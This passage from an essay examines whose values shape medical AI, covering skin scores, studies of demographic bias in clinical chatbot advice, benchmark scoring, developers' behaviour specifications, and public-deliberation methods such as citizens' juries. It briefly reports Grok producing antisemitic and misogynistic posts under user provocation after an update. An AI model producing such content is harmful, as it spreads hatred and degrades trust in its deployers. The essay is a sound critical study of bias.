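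Skin scores raise a similar problem. Pooth, Sattler and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming Skin Quality Evaluation With AI*, describe the Skin Quality Index, which combines measures related to even tone, even surface, firmness and "glow" into one number. They present such scores as objective, but acknowledge that people labelling the training photographs may disagree about what counts as glow, and that AI could steer patients towards a single ideal of beauty. Pooth works for the company whose software produces the index. Even a perfectly repeatable score depends on a decision about what good skin is. If the index counts freckles as uneven tone, a patient who likes her freckles will see her score improve as they fade.

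Chatbots' answers can contain similar assumptions. In *Accuracy, readability, and bias of GPT-4o mini responses to oculoplastic patient questions*, Henry, Staes and colleagues (2026) put 33 questions about eyelid conditions, facial ageing and related surgery to a small OpenAI model in September 2024. Six specialist surgeons rated each answer. They agreed that the answer was biased in 8% of the 198 ratings, disagreed in 65% and were neutral in the rest.

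The low figure can't show that the answers were neutral, because the surgeons could report only what looked like bias to them. The study defined bias as unsupported assumptions, inappropriate generalisations or potentially misleading content. If the chatbot told someone with heavy eyelids that surgery would correct their tired appearance, a surgeon who performs this operation every week might not notice an unsupported assumption, while someone who had never considered their eyelids a defect might object. The six surgeons had similar specialist training, and no patients rated the answers. The researchers had also told the chatbot to answer as an expert in the surgeons' field.

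The total could also hide strong disagreement among the surgeons. If one surgeon had given all 16 ratings that reported bias, that surgeon would have found bias in nearly half of the answers. Henry and colleagues caution that a low score doesn't prove bias was absent, because bias can appear in word choice or in assumptions about what patients want. A better test would include raters with different backgrounds and views about cosmetic surgery.

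Chatbots that accept photographs could make other unwarranted judgements. Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026), in *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, found that GPT-4o consistently judged people's competence and trustworthiness from their faces. If it did this while advising a patient, it might present an ordinary feature as something to correct.

### What else could surgeons aim for?

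One alternative is to concentrate on function. Abbate and colleagues say that jaw surgeons originally aimed to restore the bite without considering the effect on the face, and began to plan for both in the 1990s. Chewing, speech and breathing are easier to test than beauty, and people with different tastes can agree that they matter. But two operations might correct a bite equally well and produce different faces, and a surgeon who considered only function would have no reason to prefer either. This approach also neglects patients who seek surgery because they are unhappy with how they look.

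Norms for specific populations would avoid judging everyone by white faces. However, Kumar and Varshney report that patients of Middle Eastern and North African descent often want a more refined nasal tip while keeping the height of the bridge. A surgeon following a European norm might change too much of such a patient's nose, and one following the average for the patient's own population might see no reason to change anything. It is also unclear which norm would apply to someone whose parents come from different populations.

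Some researchers use apparent age as the target, which is easy to understand. *Artificial Intelligence and Esthetics* describes a study of 48 Chinese women who had facelifts. A year later, software estimated that they looked 3.75 years younger and human observers estimated 4.51 years, while the women reported a larger change. This target assumes that looking younger is better, and someone still has to decide whose estimate to use.

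Questionnaires let patients judge the results they have to live with. But their answers depend partly on what they expected. If a simulation looked too good, a patient may be disappointed by a result that would otherwise have pleased them. The people who write the questionnaire also decide which aspects of appearance and daily life it covers.

For adults, the patient's own goal seems the best place to start, within the limits of what is safe and possible. An attractiveness score might still help a patient who wants to know how strangers would react, as long as the surgeon explains who supplied the ratings. The main weakness of starting with patients' goals is that these come partly from the same celebrities, filters and simulators that influence the software. Patients may also want something that surgery can't achieve, or that would make it harder to breathe or chew.

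There is little evidence about how best to help patients work out what they want. *Shared Decision-Making in Cosmetic Procedures and Aesthetic Plastic Surgery* (Daskalopoulou and Vourtsis, 2026) reviewed 38 studies. Two that directly tested ways of supporting patients' decisions had only 20 and 17 participants. Most of the studies concerned AI and measured things like accuracy and usability. None of these gave concrete evidence that the tools improved decisions.

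A public health service also can't decide whether to pay for the operation from the patient's goal alone, since many people may want surgery that it can't afford. A baby who needs a first cleft lip repair can't state a goal, so parents and surgeons have to choose for the child, who may grow up to want something different.

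## Whose values does a medical language model apply?

It is harder to say whose values a medical chatbot applies than whose taste an attractiveness model reflects, because anyone can find out who rated the attractiveness model's training photographs. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict the next word and can then answer questions on almost any subject. It has no single label or fixed threshold. When a patient has an 8% risk of heart disease, QRISK3 reports that figure and NICE's guideline sets the cut-off at 10%. A chatbot might simply tell the patient that the risk is "fairly low". Those words have much the same effect as a threshold, but nobody at the company that built the chatbot decided that 8% is low.

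### How values get into an answer

*Algorithmic Bias, Generalist Models, and Clinical Medicine* (Keeling, 2023) contrasts narrow models, trained for one clinical task, with generalist models, which learn language first and are then adapted to medicine. A narrow model for lung scans learns from scans that experts have labelled benign or malignant. A generalist model learns by predicting words in sources such as Wikipedia, so it learns the ordinary uses of "mild", "normal" and "family" along with facts about drugs.

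Developers influence this stage mainly by choosing the text. Keeling describes a large collection of web text that its makers filtered with a public list of obscene words. The list included "twink", a slang term for a young gay man, so the filter may also have removed pages where gay people talk to one another. A model trained on the remaining pages might answer gay people's questions about sexual health less well. Models can also learn outdated standards from old text. *Same child, different risk* describes work by Omiye and colleagues, who found that four major commercial models repeated debunked medical claims about race.

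Next, people or other models judge sample answers, and developers train the model to give more answers like the ones the judges prefer. For LaMDA, an early Google chatbot, paid online workers tried to provoke inappropriate answers, and annotators marked what was wrong with each answer. Google used these judgements to teach the model to screen its own output. Keeling, who worked at Google Research, thinks a therapy chatbot would need mental health professionals to do this job, because such a chatbot has to be able to discuss suicide, drugs and sex.

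Developers also write guidance on how the model should behave, which they use in training. A hospital or an app company that builds a product on the model can then add its own instructions, which patients usually don't see. For example, an insurer could tell its chatbot to mention the cheapest suitable treatment first. The patient's wording matters too, since "Is it safe to skip the statin?" and "How can I avoid a heart attack?" may lead the model to give different answers about the same 8% risk.

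With so many influences, the source of a bias can be hard to find. Keeling imagines a hospital that adapts a language model to predict violence from psychiatric notes. The model has learned from general text to associate words such as "resist" and "non-compliant" with violence, and there is evidence that American clinicians use such words more often about Black patients. If the notes exaggerate how uncooperative these patients are, the model will overestimate their risk. This would happen even with no missing records or wrong labels, and collecting more notes of the same kind wouldn't help.

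### Judgements inside ordinary words

Keeling uses the term "perspectival bias" for value judgements implicit in how a model uses or defines words. For example, a therapy chatbot that defines a family as a man and a woman who marry and have children could alienate a patient with two mothers. Similarly, a chatbot on a children's ward might ask patients whether they miss home. If it explains "home" as a house in a fixed place, a child from a Traveller family may feel that the question is meant for somebody else.

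These answers might be equally accurate for every group on a test of medical knowledge, so comparing error rates wouldn't reveal the problem. When developers compare how a diagnostic model performs across groups, they assume that its mistakes can be counted.

Perspectival bias can also affect treatment decisions. Keeling's example is PrEP, a drug that prevents HIV infection. If a chatbot says PrEP is likely to cause a "mild" reduction in kidney function, a patient may conclude that the risk isn't worth worrying about. That could be reasonable for someone whose partner has HIV and unreasonable for someone with weak kidneys and little chance of catching it.

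Giving numbers instead of adjectives would help, but it wouldn't remove every judgement. A chatbot could tell the patient with the 8% risk that 8 people in 100 like them will develop heart disease within ten years, or that 92 in 100 won't. Both statements are true, but they may leave different impressions. The chatbot also has to choose which side effects to mention, since few patients would want to read a full list.

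### The same illness in different patients

Researchers can test for some of these tilts by varying the patient's background while keeping the illness the same. In April 2025, Omar and colleagues published a large test of this kind in *Nature Medicine*. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, they gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models' advice on urgency, testing, treatment and mental health assessment sometimes changed with the patient's background. They recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further tests for low-income patients.

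Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024) describe the method in more detail in an earlier, smaller version of the study, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*. They had another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write 500 emergency cases. Two doctors checked 200 of them and revised fewer than 5%. Each case had one version that left out the patient's background and 23 that added a label such as "Black", "homeless" or "bisexual". Nine models answered four multiple-choice questions about every version, for a total of 432,000 answers. The table shows some of the differences between the answers for labelled and unlabelled versions.

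| Model | Label | Recommendation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Homeless | Mental health assessment | +73.3% |
| GPT-4o | Transgender man | Mental health assessment | +40.6% |
| Qwen-2-72B | Bisexual | Mental health assessment | +36.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Arab | Mental health assessment | −8.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Homeless | Level of hospital care | +13.6% |
| Qwen-2-72B | High income | Amount of testing | +7.4% |
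| Llama-3.1-70B | Black | Urgency | +2.7% |

The largest effects were in mental health, where every model showed some. Only two of the nine models showed significant differences in urgency, and those were small. The effects may be smaller in a hospital, because the models in the test had to pick an option and couldn't ask the patient anything.

All nine are now old models, but researchers have kept running similar tests. Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, wrote 100 emergency cases, varied who the patient was and how much clinical detail each case gave, and collected 2,040,000 responses from 12 models. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, studied emergency triage and looked for biases that depend on sex and race together. They found that language models performed better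 than conventional machine learning when data were missing or patients were unlike those in the training set, so a hospital might have good reasons to use one despite its biases.

The bias doesn't always run in the same direction. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a 2025 test of three popular Chinese models, found that Qwen recommended more transfers for uninsured patients and less pain medication for women. Baichuan was more likely than the other two to leave ethnic minorities out of cases it wrote for medical students. A correction that suits one model or task could therefore make another worse. Safavi-Naini, Meftah and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* that a system's test results in one clinical role and setting are very weak evidence of how it will do in another.

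### When should the advice change?

In an earlier paper, Omar and colleagues measured bias as the size of the difference between a group's average score and the score for patients without a label. By this standard, any change in advice counts as bias, whichever way it goes.

Different groups of patients sometimes need different care. A model that recommended the same dose of Ambien for men and women would pass a test of this kind while repeating the mistake that left many women unfit to drive the next morning. Someone with pneumonia who sleeps on the street may need a hospital bed when a person with a warm flat doesn't, so part of the 13.6% increase for homeless patients could be justified. Ordering more scans for the rich is much harder to defend, because if two patients have the same headache and the same examination findings, income doesn't make a brain tumour more likely.

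It is less clear whether models should recommend mental health assessments more often for gay and bisexual people. Depression is more common among them, so checking more often might catch more of it. That may justify asking one more question at a routine appointment, but it is a weak reason to assess somebody who came in with a broken wrist, and a patient may reasonably take it as a sign that the hospital sees their sexuality as an illness.

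Comparing groups can't settle how many assessments a model should recommend. Suppose doctors review 100 cases and agree that 10 call for an assessment. The table shows how often three imaginary models recommend one.

| | No label | Labelled bisexual |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 60 |
| Model B | 2 | 10 |
| Model C | 60 | 60 |

Models A and B both treat bisexual patients differently from other patients, but Model B recommends the right number of assessments for bisexual patients and too few for everyone else. Model C has no gap between groups, but it recommends 50 needless assessments for each. Recognizing these errors requires the doctors' figure of 10 for comparison.

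Reports of the 2025 study can blur the difference between unequal advice and wrong advice. TechTarget reported that models sent some LGBTQIA+ patients for mental health assessments six to seven times more often "than clinically indicated". *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes the same figure as a comparison with other groups. Only TechTarget's description of the figure means that the advice was wrong, though the review adds that clinical reasoning and guidelines didn't support the differences. Tessler and colleagues built their dizziness cases from published diagnostic guidelines, so they can compare the models' answers with those guidelines as well as with the answers for the unlabelled patient.

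The unlabelled patient isn't a neutral reference point. If a case doesn't mention housing, a model will probably answer as though the patient has a home. It may also guess details from the way a patient writes. Dunivin, Han and Bollenbocher (2026), in *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation*, asked GPT-4o to guess whether a man or a woman had written each of several angry online reviews of doctors. At first it answered "woman" for nearly all of them and was right 53% of the time. When the researchers told it to consider emotion and style, accuracy rose to 62%, and to 70% for the reviews where it cited those cues. So deleting a patient's sex from a message may not stop a model from reacting to it, just as postcodes can still indicate race after race is deleted from a dataset.

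### Who writes the marking scheme?

Doctors wrote the scoring standard for HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots that OpenAI released in May 2025. OpenAI recruited 262 doctors, who had practised in 60 countries between them. They wrote 48,562 criteria for judging answers in 5,000 health conversations and gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the answer's score is the points it earns divided by the most it could have earned.

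The points reflect values as well as medical knowledge. Suppose an answer to the statin question can earn points for making a clear recommendation and for asking what matters to the patient. One doctor gives 8 points for the recommendation and 2 for asking, and another does the reverse. A chatbot that makes a clear recommendation without asking scores 80% under the first doctor's scheme and 20% under the second's, even though the doctors agree about statins.

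OpenAI found that the grading model agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another. This is reassuring if the doctors' disagreements are mistakes, but less so if they come from different views of good care. OpenAI also released a stricter version with 34 criteria that several doctors had endorsed, which makes the scores more dependable but leaves out the issues on which doctors differ. The doctors came from 60 countries, making them a far more varied panel than most in this field, but patients might give more points for things that doctors overlook.

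The broader standard for OpenAI's models is its Model Spec, a public description of how they should behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's reason was that instructions can't cover every situation, so a model needs to understand what people are trying to achieve.

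OpenAI sets the boundaries for its models, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Most of the rules are defaults that developers and users can change (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026). A hospital could therefore make its chatbot more cautious or more blunt than the standard product.

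The five values can conflict, though few people would object to any one of them. Imagine a patient who says, "I've decided to stop my blood thinner, so please don't lecture me." Respecting the patient's choice favours a short answer, while minimising harm favours a warning about strokes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary on the changes, says that the values are often in conflict and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what the model should do in hard cases. However, under a passage of the Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, the model should raise consequences the user may have overlooked, but should not treat its own guess about what the user would eventually decide as the user's decision. For the blood thinner, that suggests giving one clear warning and then helping the patient stop as safely as possible.

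Other developers have written similar documents. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) says that the company uses the document in training and that its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as described, and OpenAI has asked the public where it disagrees with the new balance. The documents also don't control everything that reaches a medical chatbot. In November 2026, Mount Sinai announced a study finding that drug adverts can influence the treatments AI recommends.

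### Putting a price on a diagnosis

Developers can set some values much more openly than this. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, has a language model act as a panel of doctors, one of whom argues against wasteful tests. The system starts with a short description of a patient, then asks questions and orders tests, each of which has a price.

In June 2025, Microsoft's researchers reported results on 304 difficult cases from a medical journal. One version of the system reached the right diagnosis in 79.9% of cases, at an average cost of $2,396 per case. Another version, set up for accuracy, was right in 85.5% of cases, at an average cost of $7,184. For every 1,000 patients, the second version would make about 56 more correct diagnoses and cost about $4.8 million more, or roughly $85,000 for each extra correct diagnosis. A hospital that knows these figures can debate whether the extra accuracy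 is worth the money. With an ordinary chatbot, the hospital would have to guess how much weight, if any, the model gives to cost.

The price list leaves out the pain of a biopsy and the worry of waiting for a result, so a cheap test that hurts counts as better than a more expensive one that doesn't. All the patients in the journal's cases were ill, so the results can't show how much needless testing the system would order for healthy people.

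### Do developers have to take sides?

Dunivin and colleagues think developers have focused too much on suppressing any mention of identity. They want models to practise "bias negotiation", which means working out when a patient's identity matters, saying so, expressing uncertainty and inviting correction. A model should consider the harm of both ignoring identity and bringing it up. One of their examples is a child who may have autism or ADHD. Girls often show distress differently from boys, and clinicians have long overlooked them, so a model that ignored the child's sex could repeat this error while seeming fair.

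To do this, they argue, a developer has to choose a normative position and make the model's reasoning fit it, because libertarians and egalitarians, for example, disagree about what counts as a harm and which trade-offs are acceptable. They conclude that the design can't be pluralist "in any strong sense".

A chatbot could instead adopt each patient's values, which could work well for the statin decision. By the formula for treatment thresholds, a patient with an 8% risk should take the drug if they think missing a needed treatment is more than 11.5 times as bad as taking an unnecessary one. The chatbot could explain both outcomes and ask how the patient feels about them, so its developer wouldn't need an opinion about how bad it is to take a tablet every day. It could then give different advice to two people with the same risk.

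But the developer would still have decided that the patient's opinion is the one that counts. That seems right for statins, because the patient takes the tablets and bears the risk of a heart attack. It is more doubtful for antibiotics, since each unnecessary course helps resistant bacteria spread to other people. It fails for intensive care beds, because nearly every patient would say that going without one is extremely bad, so their opinions can't determine who gets one. Some families expect doctors to tell them about a cancer diagnosis before telling the patient. The developer takes a side on this whether the chatbot always puts the patient first or defers to the family.

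The chatbot also has to find out what the patient values. It could guess from their religion or nationality, which risks stereotyping, or it could ask. When Dunivin and colleagues interviewed several chatbots in November 2024, the Chinese model DeepThink-R1 suggested asking people who want a recipe whether they avoid any ingredients for religious, ethical or allergy reasons. The interviewer objected that people don't always know which parts of their identity matter. A woman with jaw pain may not know that it can be a sign of a heart attack, so a chatbot that waits for her to mention her sex could miss one. DeepThink-R1 then suggested describing what others have faced and letting the user decide whether it applies. This is sensible, but a chatbot's account of what it would do is weak evidence of what it does, and Dunivin and colleagues acknowledge they didn't test the models in realistic situations.

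Dunivin and colleagues' conclusion holds for strong pluralism, because no design can be equally acceptable to people who think patients should decide and people who think families or doctors should. But a developer who commits to letting patients decide, within limits that protect others, can serve patients with very different values. Dunivin and colleagues' framework already includes the user's goals and preferences. This commitment is much narrower than a choice between progressive and conservative politics, but it still needs a defence, particularly for the limits.

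### The American neutrality rule

A US executive order of July 2025 requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Dunivin and colleagues quote its requirement that models be free of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order allows a model to express ideological judgements when a user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies in guidance to write the two principles into their contracts and to ask suppliers for documents about their models. A chatbot that the Department of Veterans Affairs bought for its hospitals would have to comply.

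The case for such a rule is reasonable. A public hospital shouldn't give patients a chatbot that mixes party politics into advice about blood pressure, and a buyer is entitled to specify what it wants. Requiring truthfulness is also useful when a question has a factual answer, such as whether women clear a drug more slowly than men.

It helps less when people disagree about which facts should decide the matter. Suppose a veteran asks whether the hospital was right to stop using race to estimate kidney function. One official might say that an answer supporting the change sacrifices accuracy to ideology, since the gap in errors between Black patients and others more than doubled. Another might say that an answer supporting the old equation is ideological, because that equation treats race as biology and can keep Black patients waiting longer for a transplant. A chatbot could explain both views,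 but laboratory software has to print one estimate, and an official who calls that estimate neutral has already decided which error matters more.

Dunivin and colleagues similarly object that "political bias" and "truthfulness" are open to dispute, so the policy lets the government use contracts to discipline developers whose models treat identity in ways it dislikes. They also noticed that GPT-5 seemed less politically forthright, and Claude 4 less earnestly compassionate, than the models they had interviewed before the order. They call these impressions anecdotal, and they can't show that the order caused the changes.

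Their other example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, after an update meant to make it less politically correct, it produced antisemitic and misogynistic posts and called itself "MechaHitler". The company apologised and said the update had made the chatbot too easy for users to provoke. In this case, removing one set of restraints left the model open to the values of whoever was provoking it, though a single failure proves little about neutrality.

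## How can people who disagree settle on a standard?

A government that writes a disputed standard into its contracts imposes it on developers. Developers do the same to patients when they build one into a model, and most patients never learn that anyone made a choice. Even if the developers' moral views are right, patients can fairly ask what entitles a software company to apply those views to them.

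Critics of algorithms face a similar question. Someone who calls a hospital's software biased usually wants the hospital to fix it or stop using it, but the hospital may not share the critic's idea of fairness.

### Demands that nobody could reasonably reject

In *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* (2025), Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer argue that regulators, ethics committees and activists shouldn't impose most current accounts of algorithmic bias on people who reject them. They say that calling an algorithm biased in public life amounts to demanding that someone change it. In their view, people who have power over others, or are trying to exert it, may make a moral demand only if nobody could reasonably disagree with it, because otherwise they are just imposing their will on others. Most accounts of bias fail this test because they assume egalitarianism, the view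 that inequality is bad in itself, which people can reasonably reject.

Philosophers call this requirement public justification. Barrett and Schmidt's *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification* describes the usual version, which applies to what the state does. Muralidharan and colleagues extend it to guidelines, campaigns and some academic papers. They count a disagreement as reasonable only if it could persist between well-motivated people who reason flawlessly and have equally good evidence. They think some vaccine mandates meet the requirement, because even libertarians should object to exposing other people to a serious risk.

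Muralidharan and colleagues' main example is software that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Trained staff catch 90% of serious cases. The software catches 97% in members of an ethnic group, M, and 100% in everyone else. Everyone is better off with the software, but it creates a gap between the groups. A strict egalitarian would forbid the hospital to use it, and a moderate one would allow it but insist on further work to close the gap. Someone who cares only that everybody gets good enough care would see nothing wrong, since 97% is well above what patients had before. Because that view is reasonable too, they conclude that nobody should publicly demand changes on the grounds that the software is biased.

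If the software instead catches only 89% of cases in M, members of M would get worse care than the staff already provide. Using it on them would then be unjust under every theory of justice the paper considers. Even libertarians can object, because patients expect at least the normal standard of care, so the clinic would be deceiving them.

People can also disagree about who is responsible for an injustice. In another version of the example, members of M make up at least 20% of people with diabetes but only 7.3% of the patients the clinic refers to a specialist, partly because insecure, badly paid work makes it hard for them to attend screening. Of every 1,000 patients referred before the software is used, 73 are from M and 927 are not. The software would raise these numbers to about 79 and 1,030, so M's share would fall to 7.1%. Muralidharan and colleagues accept that this result may be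 unjust, but think reasonable people can deny that an eye clinic has a duty to repair the job market. They compare the clinic to Taylor Swift, whose ticket sales may widen unjust inequalities although she does nothing wrong by selling tickets.

Under the resulting narrow definition, an algorithm is biased against a group only if it is less accurate for that group, its use is unjust under even the most permissive reasonable theory of justice, and nobody could reasonably deny that its users are neglecting their responsibilities.

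### The egalitarian reply

Egalitarians can answer that this demands justification from the wrong people. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (Binns, 2017) also starts from public justification, but argues that those who make decisions by algorithm owe reasons to the people they decide about. A hospital has power over its patients, and its decision to leave its software unchanged affects people who never agreed to it.

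Suppose the developers could cheaply raise the detection rate for M from 97% to 99%. A member of M whose disease the software missed could ask why they didn't. Replying that some reasonable people consider 97% good enough would be a poor answer, especially as the software misses nobody outside M. If the most permissive theory always sets the standard, members of M have to live with one that they, too, can reasonably reject.

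Muralidharan and colleagues could reply that declining to make a demand imposes nothing on anyone. That reply is more convincing for a private firm with many competitors than for a public hospital, whose patients pay for it through taxes and often can't go elsewhere. The public justification principle is also disputed. Garofalo notes in *How to Not Go All-In on Public Justification* that many people find it too demanding and would treat public justification as one consideration among others. If people can reasonably reject the principle, it is unclear why anyone may impose it on egalitarians.

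The argument works better for setting a minimum standard than for limiting what patients may ask for. People with very different politics can agree that new software shouldn't give any group worse care than that group already gets. Designers still have to choose what to aim for above that minimum. Muralidharan and colleagues allow this, since a chief executive who decides her own company's algorithm is too biased to release isn't imposing her will on anyone.

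### Which values belong in a model?

Designers might hope for a general rule about which values they may use. In *The new demarcation problem*, the philosophers Holman and Wilholt argue that, since values inevitably influence science, philosophers should now work out which influences are legitimate. Streppel (2024), in *Demarcating value demarcation in ML*, applies their classification to machine learning. People can judge the influence of a value by:

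- the value itself, so that fairness is acceptable and racism isn't
- its results, so that any value is acceptable if the model performs well
- its role, so that a value may help decide how much evidence is enough but may not dictate the conclusion
- other people's expectations, such as the standards that users rely on developers to follow
- the whole social system in which the developers work

Streppel finds that most people in machine learning judge by values or by results. Judging by values brings back the original problem, since people have different values and rank them differently. Those who judge by results tend to use technical measures of performance, which can miss real harm.

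Streppel proposes testing any such rule by whether it leads to "contextually adequate" models, an idea from the philosopher Wendy Parker's work on scientific models. Developers state what a model is for, then check that it suits the thing it represents, the people who will use it, their methods and the circumstances they work in. For example, a system that advises doctors might be accurate everywhere but inadequate in a region where doctors trust it too much or too little.

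This advice is useful, but it depends on having an acceptable purpose. The eye software passes if it is meant to find more disease, but fails if it is meant to narrow the gap between M and everyone else. Streppel says that people should sometimes reject a purpose outright, but the test doesn't settle who should decide. Streppel also favours an approach that aims to promote social justice, which is the kind of disputed purpose that Muralidharan and colleagues want to keep out of public demands. People who disagree about the purpose therefore need a fair way to choose one.

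### Consensus among experts

Medicine often leaves such choices to experts. Committees can end up following their most senior member, so organisers sometimes use the Delphi method, developed in the 1950s by researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank. The organisers send each panel member a list of statements. Members rate each one privately, often from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree), and may give reasons. The organisers then circulate a summary without names, and everyone rates the statements again. There are usually two or three rounds in total. A statement passes if enough members support it, for example if at least 75% rate it 7 or higher. The organisers should set this threshold before the first round.

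Suppose 20 experts consider whether a 3-point gap in detection rates is acceptable. In the first round, 12 (60%) say it is. If three others change their minds after reading the reasons, 15 out of 20 (75%) agree and the statement passes. But it also passes if nobody changes their mind and four of the eight dissenters stop replying, because 12 out of 16 is also 75%. Readers who learn only that the panel reached consensus can't tell which happened, or whether the three who changed their ratings were persuaded or just tired of disagreeing. If consensus required 80% agreement, the statement would fail in both cases.

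Anonymity protects junior members from pressure by senior ones, but it can't supply knowledge that the whole panel lacks. If all 20 are eye specialists at large hospitals, they may all underestimate how hard it is for someone in insecure work to come back for a second appointment. Their agreement will make the mistaken estimate look more reliable. The Delphi method is a sensible way to estimate how often untreated retinopathy leads to blindness. The panel's judgment carries less authority on how much a gap between groups matters, because eye specialists aren't experts on that.

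### Fair decisions without agreement

Norman Daniels, a philosopher, and James Sabin, a psychiatrist, assumed that people would go on disagreeing about how to share out health care. In the late 1990s, with American insurers in mind, they proposed "accountability for reasonableness", a set of conditions under which people could accept a decision as legitimate even if they would have decided differently. There are four:

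- Publicity: the decision-makers publish their decision and their reasons.
- Relevance: fair-minded people would accept those reasons as relevant to meeting patients' needs with limited resources.
- Revision and appeals: people can challenge the decision, and the decision-makers revise it when they learn of better evidence or arguments.
- Enforcement: somebody makes sure that the decision-makers meet the other three conditions.

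Britain's liver score failed the third condition, at least for individual patients, who had no way to appeal until the recent review proposed one.

These conditions are easier to meet than public justification, because a person can accept that a reason is relevant and still think that other reasons outweigh it. They also settle fewer disagreements. They would rule out choosing a hospital's software because a director's brother sells it. But if one committee gives livers to the sickest patients and another gives them to those who would gain the most years of life, both could meet all four conditions and still rank the same two patients in opposite orders, since fair-minded people can accept either reason.

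### Asking a jury of citizens

Daniels and Sabin's conditions leave open who should sit on the committee. One answer is a citizens' jury, a small group of ordinary people who hear from experts, discuss a question and make recommendations. *Ideometrics* credits the method to Ned Crosby, an American researcher, and says the first jury, in 1974, dealt with health policy.

*How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* (Carter, Aquino and colleagues, 2024) reports on a national jury that met in 2023. A recruitment agency invited 6,000 randomly chosen households, and 109 eligible people replied. The agency selected people from this group at random, matching the population as far as possible by gender, age, ancestry, education and place of residence. It excluded anyone directly involved in developing AI, anyone with a clinical job, and anyone who couldn't take part in a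 discussion in English. Thirty jurors took part, and each received A$1,015.

The organisers asked the jurors when, if ever, Australian health systems should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. Over 15 days online, they watched videos by four experts, read case studies and sent in questions. Then 28 of them met for three days in Sydney, where they questioned the experts in person and wrote recommendations in their own words. A recommendation needed the support of at least 24 jurors.

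The jury made 15 recommendations. It wanted a national charter for AI in health care, run by an independent body whose chair had no ties to the health system or investors. It also wanted ongoing checks that benefits outweigh harms, training for health workers before they use a system, compulsory reporting of bad outcomes, and a right for patients to refuse AI. Thirteen recommendations were unanimous. Two jurors worried about extending a right of access to AI beyond citizens and residents. Another objected to making diverse training data compulsory, because specialised datasets might serve minority groups better. Carter and colleagues point out that this juror wanted health equity as much as the others but disagreed about how to achieve it.

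One recommendation was that AI should perform at least as well as current care, which is close to the minimum that Muralidharan and colleagues defend. But it doesn't specify whether the software must meet that standard for each group. If M makes up 20% of patients with the disease, software that catches 89% of cases in M and 100% in everyone else catches 97.8% overall. That is well above the staff's 90%, yet members of M would get worse care than before. Other recommendations ask for attention to underrepresented groups, but none includes a figure or specifies which measure of fairness to use. A developer could learn from this jury what the public cares about, but not how to set a threshold.

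A narrower question can produce a more usable answer. In 2019, two British juries considered whether AI should explain its decisions even if this made it less accurate. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* reports that jurors preferred accuracy in stroke care and kidney transplants, but not in recruitment or criminal justice. The wording of the question also matters. *Assessing the Quality of Community Jury Deliberations*, a 2025 comparison of online and in-person juries, found that both considered the effects on society well, but the in-person jurors explored some issues in less detail, possibly because they had spent so long debating what the first question meant.

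The voting rule also affects what a jury seems to want. *IPPOSI Citizens' Jury on AI in Healthcare* (Saintraint, 2025) describes an Irish jury of 24 people who considered in 2024 whether the country should use more AI in health care. Jurors rated each proposal "love it", "like it", "live with it", "lament it" or "loathe it", and it passed if at least 80% chose one of the first three. A proposal that nobody liked could pass if 20 jurors were willing to live with it. This is a good way to find a standard that people can tolerate, as long as nobody mistakes the result for enthusiasm. The jury made 25 recommendations, including a regulator for health AI with powers set out in law. *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (The Irish Times, 2025) reports that the recommendations were based on a belief that AI should always work alongside humans.

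Juries have other weaknesses. Only 1.8% of the invited Australian households produced an eligible volunteer, and Carter and colleagues accept that the volunteers may have been unusually civic-minded. About 37% of the jurors had a degree, compared with 26% of the population. The four experts were also co-authors of the study. They checked one another's presentations, but the jurors would have had little chance of noticing a blind spot that all four shared.

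Governments can also convene a jury and then ignore its recommendations. *Artificial intelligence in health care*, an editorial published with the Australian results, argues that the exercise will have real value only if the health system carries out the recommendations and keeps involving the public. The Irish government had not responded to the jurors' letter by February 2025, but ministers had received it only that month.

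*Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods* (Frost, Aquino and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to check the quality of a jury, using a survey of jurors, transcripts of their discussions and the organisers' documents. The check includes whether the organisers framed the question neutrally and made clear how decision-makers would use the answer. The researchers tried it on the Australian jury and found several strengths and some things to improve. Four of the five authors had helped run that jury, so an outside assessment would be more convincing.

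### Turning public opinion into weights

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) went further than the juries by turning people's moral judgements into numbers that software could use. A kidney exchange is for patients whose willing donors have incompatible kidneys. In the simplest case, two patients swap donors. Software searches for the combination of swaps that allows the most transplants, but several combinations may allow the same number, so it needs a way to choose between them.

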